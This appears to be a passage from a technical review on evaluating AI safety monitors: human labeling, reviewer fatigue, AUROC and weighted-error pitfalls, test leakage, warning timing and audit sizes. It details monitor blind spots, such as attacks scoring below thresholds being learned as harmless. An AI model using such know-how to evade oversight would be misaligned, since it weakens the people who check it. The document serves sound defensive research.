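With an overlap of 0.3, the monitor may have found the right event and been off by a few steps, since two ten-step periods that share five steps overlap by only 0.33. But its warnings and the person's interventions were on average 24 to 89 steps apart, depending on the task, so some clearly didn't match.

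To measure how well the system used human help, Liu and colleagues adapted an existing measure called return on human effort:

normalised return = success rate / (1 + H/T)

The measure divides a system's success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of human interventions and T is the number of time steps. A system that succeeds 95% of the time with H/T at 0.2 scores 0.79. One that succeeds 90% of the time with H/T at 0.05 scores 0.86, although it fails twice as often. The measure fits tasks where a failure means starting again. Where a failure can injure someone, a team should set its own weights for failures and for people's time.

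One person supervised each task, so the labels reflect that person's caution and habits. A nervous supervisor who takes over early would train a monitor that calls for help early. The researchers suggest a larger study of how people intervene, and note that their tasks were slow enough for a person to recover from most mistakes.

### Fewer labels and quicker corrections

Later work has mostly tried to learn more from each human label. *SAFE* (2025) labels each robot run once, as a success or failure, and learns to use the robot model's internal activations to score the risk at every step. Such labels take little effort, but collecting examples of failure requires the robot to fail, which Liu's method avoids.

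*RoboMonitor* (2026) first trains its monitor on a prediction task that needs no human labels. With 52 labeled runs, the monitor identified the current phase of a task 93% of the time, better than two other models trained on 100 runs. In use it never triggered a recovery by mistake, and the robot completed 39 of 40 simulated trials and 35 of 40 real ones.

Other systems change the monitor without retraining it. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a person's correction edits the stored examples that define what is normal. The quality engineers who already review the errors can make these corrections without waiting for a machine learning team. The paper also describes a method by Vishwakarma and colleagues that uses feedback on flagged cases to adjust the threshold while guaranteeing a limit on the false positive rate.

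*NPO* (2025) turns operators' reactions into numeric labels, with 0 for a decision that an operator overrides. Its override logging and threshold tuning run in large-scale operations, but its learning curves come from simulation. The paper assumes that operators' feedback is trustworthy because their organisations formally investigate incidents. Where nobody checks the overrides, a hasty override would become a wrong label.

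### Missed cases get no label

If people label only what the monitor flags, they never find out about the cases it misses. Lukina and colleagues can calculate precision during use only from images that the monitor flagged and a person then labeled, and they can't calculate recall from these images.

The corrections are also one-sided, because nobody knows about the images the monitor misses. False alarms eventually raise the threshold in their system, so the monitor can become less sensitive while its measured precision improves.

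In the worked example of a million chatbot exchanges, a stricter setting cuts the flags from 1,090 to 160 and raises precision from 8% to 38%, but the monitor then misses 40 harmful exchanges instead of 10. A team that has only the reviewed flags would conclude that the monitor has improved a great deal.

Retraining can make a monitor worse at detecting new kinds of attack. If a new kind of attack scores below the threshold, it never enters the training data as an attack. If the team also treats unflagged cases as harmless, the monitor learns to give that attack an even lower score.

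Liu's first round avoided this bias because the person watched everything. In later rounds, the labels came mainly from moments that the monitor had flagged for human help. The team could still count the failures because a failed robot task is usually obvious afterwards, but a chatbot's harmful answer may never be noticed.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of unflagged cases. This is expensive when harm is rare. If 10 harmful exchanges remain among nearly a million unflagged ones, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none.

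Reviewers can find more missed exchanges by sampling high scores more heavily. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed exchanges are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. A random 1,000 of these would contain 1.6 on average, and each one found would count as five in an estimate of the group's total, because the team reviewed a fifth of the group. The team should still sample some low-scoring cases, since an attack unlike anything in the training data may get a very low score.

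### Review as a budget

With the looser setting, the team has 1,090 flags to review. At three minutes each, this takes about 55 hours. If the reviewers have only 20 hours, they can read 400 flags.

If reviewers pick 400 exchanges at random, they will find about 33 of the 90 harmful ones. With the stricter setting, they can review all 160 flagged exchanges in 8 hours and find 60 harmful ones, which leaves 12 hours, enough to check 240 unflagged exchanges. A team with limited reviewing time can therefore find more harmful exchanges by flagging fewer, as long as the monitor ranks the harmful ones high.

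Reviewers also miss some harmful exchanges, which lowers recall just as a second stage's misses do in a cascade. If they recognise 90% of the 60 harmful exchanges they read, they catch 54.

### Fatigue and over-reliance

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) combined findings from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a reviewer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk. Exhaustion and dull work weaken control and attention. Time pressure can leave a reviewer with too little knowledge or no chance to act.

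Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence. It is most likely when the system is usually right, because paying less attention then seems reasonable. People also sometimes override correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. Operators have caught real errors in some studies, and practice with deliberately faulty outputs can help, but the benefits of training and of showing confidence scores have been inconsistent.

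This evidence comes from automation in general, so it doesn't show how quickly people tire of flags from AI monitors. *RE-AD* (2026) describes software that checks whether people who label data are following the instructions. During a month of use in their daily work, the labelers accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged and dismissed 18% as false. The developers made the flags optional suggestions to prevent alert fatigue.

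The 82% may overestimate precision, because people who rely too much on the software would also accept wrong flags. The paper attributes the rate partly to users' growing experience and changes to the interface. A team can test its reviewers by adding cases with known labels to the queue. Reviewers who confirm flags on harmless cases are relying too much on the monitor, while those who dismiss harmful cases may be tired or have come to expect false alarms.

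### What a useful alarm shows

A reviewer learns little from a score alone. Suppose an agent is about to make a payment because of an instruction on a web page. A useful alarm would show the payment, the instruction, the user's original request and the rule the payment may break. It would also show how long the reviewer has to decide and what will happen if they approve, refuse or do nothing.

It is less clear when the reviewer should see the score. Lukina and colleagues show it immediately, as a measure of the monitor's confidence. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a number first can anchor on it and notice the evidence that agrees with it. Asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the score seems to partly reduce this effect, though people like such systems less. A team could use the score to order the queue and reveal it only after the reviewer has answered.

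If reviewers have to write a report only when they overrule the monitor, some will agree with it to avoid the work, and those agreements will become labels in the training data. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or overrule removes that incentive, but if it adds a minute to each review, the 20 hours of review cover 300 flags instead of 400.

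## How monitors are tested

Even with reliable labels, the choice of error metric can determine which monitor looks best. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds.

### Where AUROC misleads

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an operator can't block 20% of harmless traffic to catch it, so most of the curve covers settings that nobody would use for blocking.

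Two hypothetical monitors illustrate the effect. Monitor A scores 60% of harmful cases above every harmless one, but its scores for the other 40% are distributed like those of harmless cases. Monitor B ranks all the harmful cases at random among the highest-scoring 10% of harmless ones. The last column is calculated for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged |
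|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 1% | 1 |

Both monitors raise about 1,000 false flags, but A catches 60 times as many harmful exchanges despite its lower AUROC. B would be the better first stage of a cascade that can escalate 10% of traffic, because it would escalate every harmful exchange, while A would escalate only 64% of them. The false positive rate at which to compare monitors therefore depends on what happens after a flag.

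McKenzie and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. Their probes had a higher AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B with written instructions, but Llama caught more high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. The probes' recall was much higher at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which is one reason the researchers suggest using them as a first filter.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless test cases. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 0.1% will flag one of 1,000 harmless cases on average, but it could easily flag none or three by chance. Kramár and colleagues tested on 33,132 short ordinary prompts but only 812 long ones. Their attention probe flagged none of the 812, but its true rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.37% (at 95% confidence).

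### How the weights pick the winner

Kramár's team tested each monitor on nine sets of prompts and combined the results into one number:

weighted error = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57

F is the share of ordinary prompts that a monitor flags, H is the share of harmless cybersecurity prompts it flags, and M is the share of attacks it misses. Averaging each rate over the test sets for that type of prompt reproduces the totals the paper reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

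The weights can change the ranking even when the monitors stay the same, as these invented figures show.

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 5% | 10% |
| Attacks missed | 20% | 8% |
| Error with weights 50, 2 and 5 | 2.11% | 1.75% |
| Error with weights 50, 2 and 1 | 0.75% | 1.28% |

Q wins with the paper's weights. If missed attacks have a weight of 1 instead of 5, P wins.

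The researchers first used a weight of 1 and changed it because the resulting monitors missed too many attacks. They published both rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first with the new weights but eighth with the old one, which puts an attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks in third place. Flash makes the same errors in both rankings because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, while the probes have new thresholds that suit the new weights. Publishing only the weighted error would hide the attention probe's failure on long prompts, so the separate rates belong beside the weighted error.

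The weights and the base rate also determine how many false flags count as much as one missed attack. In a million exchanges, that number is 1,000 if there are 100 attacks, but only about 10 if there are 10,000. A team that reuses the weights for a product with a different base rate therefore changes how much a missed attack counts relative to a false flag.

### Separate data for each decision

A sound test uses one set of cases to train the monitor, another to choose the threshold and a third to measure the errors. If the team chooses the threshold on the test cases, the threshold will partly fit the peculiarities of those cases, and the measured error rate will be too low.

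Training and test sets can still overlap after exact duplicates are removed. Kramár's team built its long attack prompts by adding code to short harmful requests. Of the 2,147 long prompts, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. The team excluded these from the clean version of the test, which left 436.

Repeated attempts at a task cause a similar problem. If a probe is trained on seven runs of a task and tested on the eighth, it may recognise the task. Ruan and colleagues therefore kept all runs of a task in the same subset. In each of 20 random splits, they used 20% of the tasks to set thresholds, 20% to choose among combinations of thresholds and 60% for the test.

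Information from the future can also leak into a test. Some studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of a run, such as the first half. Nobody knows where the halfway point is until the run has ended, and the length of a run often helps predict its outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues avoid this by testing after a fixed number of turns (*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, 2026).

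Test cases should also differ from the training cases in ways that developers expect to see in use. Besides using the long prompts and rewritten attacks, Kramár's team took its ordinary training prompts from one Google product and its test prompts from another. It also set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to code, then tested on coding prompts.

A seemingly minor change to a test can greatly change a monitor's measured accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors on customer-service agents that talked to simulated customers. When a different language model played the customer, the AUROC of a monitor that compared the text with successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC of a monitor that read the agent's activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A test with only the first customer model would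 have rated the two monitors about equal.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing which comparison to report after they have the results. Fayyazi and colleagues registered their main tests and locked the plan before collecting the data. They then ran the tests on new scenarios, and they report the tests that didn't pass.

### Many training runs and the bootstrap

Luck in training affects a probe's score because each run starts from random weights. Engineers call the number that fixes this randomness the seed.

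Kramár's team trained every probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on the validation data. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed, though the median improvement was only 0.3. The best design beat the plain averaging probe by nearly 4 points, so the design mattered far more than the seed. But a difference of a few tenths of a point between two designs could be due to the seeds.

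To estimate the effect of this luck, the researchers used a bootstrap, which reuses the existing results as if they were new ones:

1. Draw 100 probes at random from a design's 100 trained probes, allowing repeats.
2. Pick the one with the lowest validation error and record its test error.
3. Do the same for a second design and note which has the lower test error.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each design wins.

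The rolling-window probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of these comparisons. It beat the final design from the AlphaEvolve search in 51%, which is no better than chance. Without the bootstrap, AlphaEvolve's design would appear better, because its reported error was 2.53% and the rolling-window probe's was 2.64%.

The paper's error bars measure different kinds of uncertainty for different monitors. For a probe, they show how much the result could change with another 100 seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran only once, with the randomness in its output switched off, so its error bars show how much the result could change with another sample of test prompts. The probes' error bars leave out this sampling uncertainty, although the probes were also tested on a sample of prompts.

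### Baselines that never read the case

A predictor can have a high AUROC without using any information from the run it scores. Esfandyaridoulabi's team gives an example with two coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, the predictor ranks 81 correctly, 18 as ties and one incorrectly. Since a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.90, although its scores don't distinguish failed attempts at a task from successful attempts at the same task.

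The researchers split the usual AUROC, which pools all runs, into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within a task) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. In the main data, which covers 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, w was less than 0.07%, so the pooled figure contains almost no information about the first part.

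| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, and nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The first 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On another large set of coding runs, predictors that read the run still had an AUROC of about 0.50 after 20 turns when compared on runs of the same task. Cho's team reported an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 for its finite-state machines, but it also pooled different tasks, so part of that result may reflect how hard the tasks were. Fayyazi's team guarded against this by calculating the AUROC separately for each combination of model and task template, then averaging.

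Run length is another baseline that a monitor should beat. Naagarajan and Streif studied silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing a task but reports no error. Counting the agent's steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, while a monitor that read activations reached 0.787. When the researchers removed the part of the monitor's score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679. The monitor therefore detects something besides length, but it beats step count by much less than it beats chance. A language model that judged the same runs labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

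Some monitors also name the step at which a run went wrong. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failed agents had given up, and the labels for those runs mark the point where they did, usually near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive mistake in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind instead of its raw accuracy.

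### Cost and live traffic

A report of a monitor's accuracy should include the cost of the same configuration at the same threshold. Kramár and colleagues do this by plotting error against cost. Their best probes have errors similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The last step before deployment is to run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did for a month with its final system. This measures delay, load and the share of traffic flagged. The share flagged can also be used to estimate the false positive rate without labelling any exchanges. If the monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges and at most 0.01% of all exchanges are harmful, the false positive rate is between about 0.04% and 0.05%.

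Recall is much harder to measure this way. Naveed and colleagues point out that true labels are often missing while a system runs, so engineers use changes in the inputs and predictions instead. These changes can indicate that the traffic no longer resembles the training data, but not how many attacks the monitor missed.

Published studies tend to be careful about some of these steps and to leave out others.

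| Study | Careful step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 100 seeds, deliberate shifts, cost beside error | No results from a trial on live traffic |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Six test sets from outside sources | Three training runs per probe; half of all test cases are high-stakes |
| Ruan and colleagues | 20 random splits by task | Replays of recorded runs in two simulated environments |
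| Fayyazi and colleagues | Registered tests on new scenarios | Mock tools instead of real systems |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Baselines that ignore the content | Only 64 successful runs among 660 |

The most common gap is the live trial. Outside researchers can rarely run one, because they have no access to a company's traffic.

### Whether a warning comes in time

A correct warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. The time between the alarm and the last moment for action has to cover the monitor's delay and the time needed to respond. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that for robots, the useful response time depends on the physical process. A robot can take longer to plan a task than to correct its grip, which has to happen fast.

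Most studies of robots measure warning time from the end of the run. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured it from the point of no return, the first tested moment from which the robot's chance of success stays at or below 10%. They estimated that chance by restoring saved moments from a simulation and letting the robot continue from each several times.

The monitor read the activations of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted probability of failure reached a threshold twice in a row.

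| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Raising the threshold therefore means that the monitor catches fewer failures in time and that its timely warnings come later. If the robot took ten steps a second, the median timely warning at the highest threshold would come 7 seconds before the failure. A person who needed 10 seconds to take over would be too late for more than half of these warnings. The percentages are rough because the test had only about 35 failures.

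Late predictions can also make a monitor look better than it is. Successful runs in this test ended early, while failed ones continued to the limit of 520 steps, so a rule that always predicts failure is almost always right near the end. The monitor's AUROC was 0.81 over all steps but 0.71 before the point of no return. In tests on agents, Esfandyaridoulabi's team handles the same problem by following one fixed group of runs, so that runs finishing early don't change the comparison.

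Warnings about a software agent's actions can become much more accurate just before the agent acts. Fayyazi's team used scenarios in which one fact determines whether an action is allowed. Right after the agent had read that fact, the activation readout predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58. Just before the tool call, the AUROC was 0.94. A warning at that point can still stop the violation if the system can hold the call, but there is no time to ask a person unless the agent waits.

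Other mistakes happen early and give no such signal. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent looking for cats in Seattle on a page already set to Columbus, Ohio. The agent added its text to the old entry instead of replacing it, and submitted the combined text at step 3 without checking. It kept retyping until the run ended at step 16. A monitor based on the agent's internal signals, such as its confidence in each word, never raised a flag, because each action looked normal on its own. A monitor that caught the mistake immediately could have saved 13 of the 16 steps.

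The fraction of a run saved by stopping early also depends on how many otherwise successful runs the operator is willing to lose. Ruan's team reports these savings for the best model in each of two environments, a crafting game and a simulated shop.

| Successful runs to keep | Tokens saved, crafting game | Tokens saved, shop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60.2% | 54.9% |
| 95% | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| 97% | 31.6% | 26.4% |

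Monitors that read only the agent's behaviour became informative around the third or fourth round. More than a third of the runs had finished by then, so there was less left to save.

Saving tokens doesn't guarantee that an agent gets more done. Esfandyaridoulabi's team replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Stopping runs early raised that number only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested had 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping runs, and task difficulty helps with that choice. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different agents and tasks. Still, a team should measure completed work as well as tokens.

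### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the probability of finding none among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges finds no harmful ones, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful.

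If only 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, passing this audit proves almost nothing, because a monitor that never flagged anything would pass 37% of the time. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of the harm, reviewers would have to establish that no more than about 1 in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful. That would require reading 300,000 unflagged exchanges and finding no harmful ones, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

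A team can test recall with far fewer cases by using known attacks. To support a claim of at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch all 299 attacks in a test. At the same confidence, a claim of at least 90% takes only 29 attacks, or 46 if the monitor misses one.

Testing a monitor on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it handles similar attacks. People adapt to monitors once they are in use, so the results overstate the protection.
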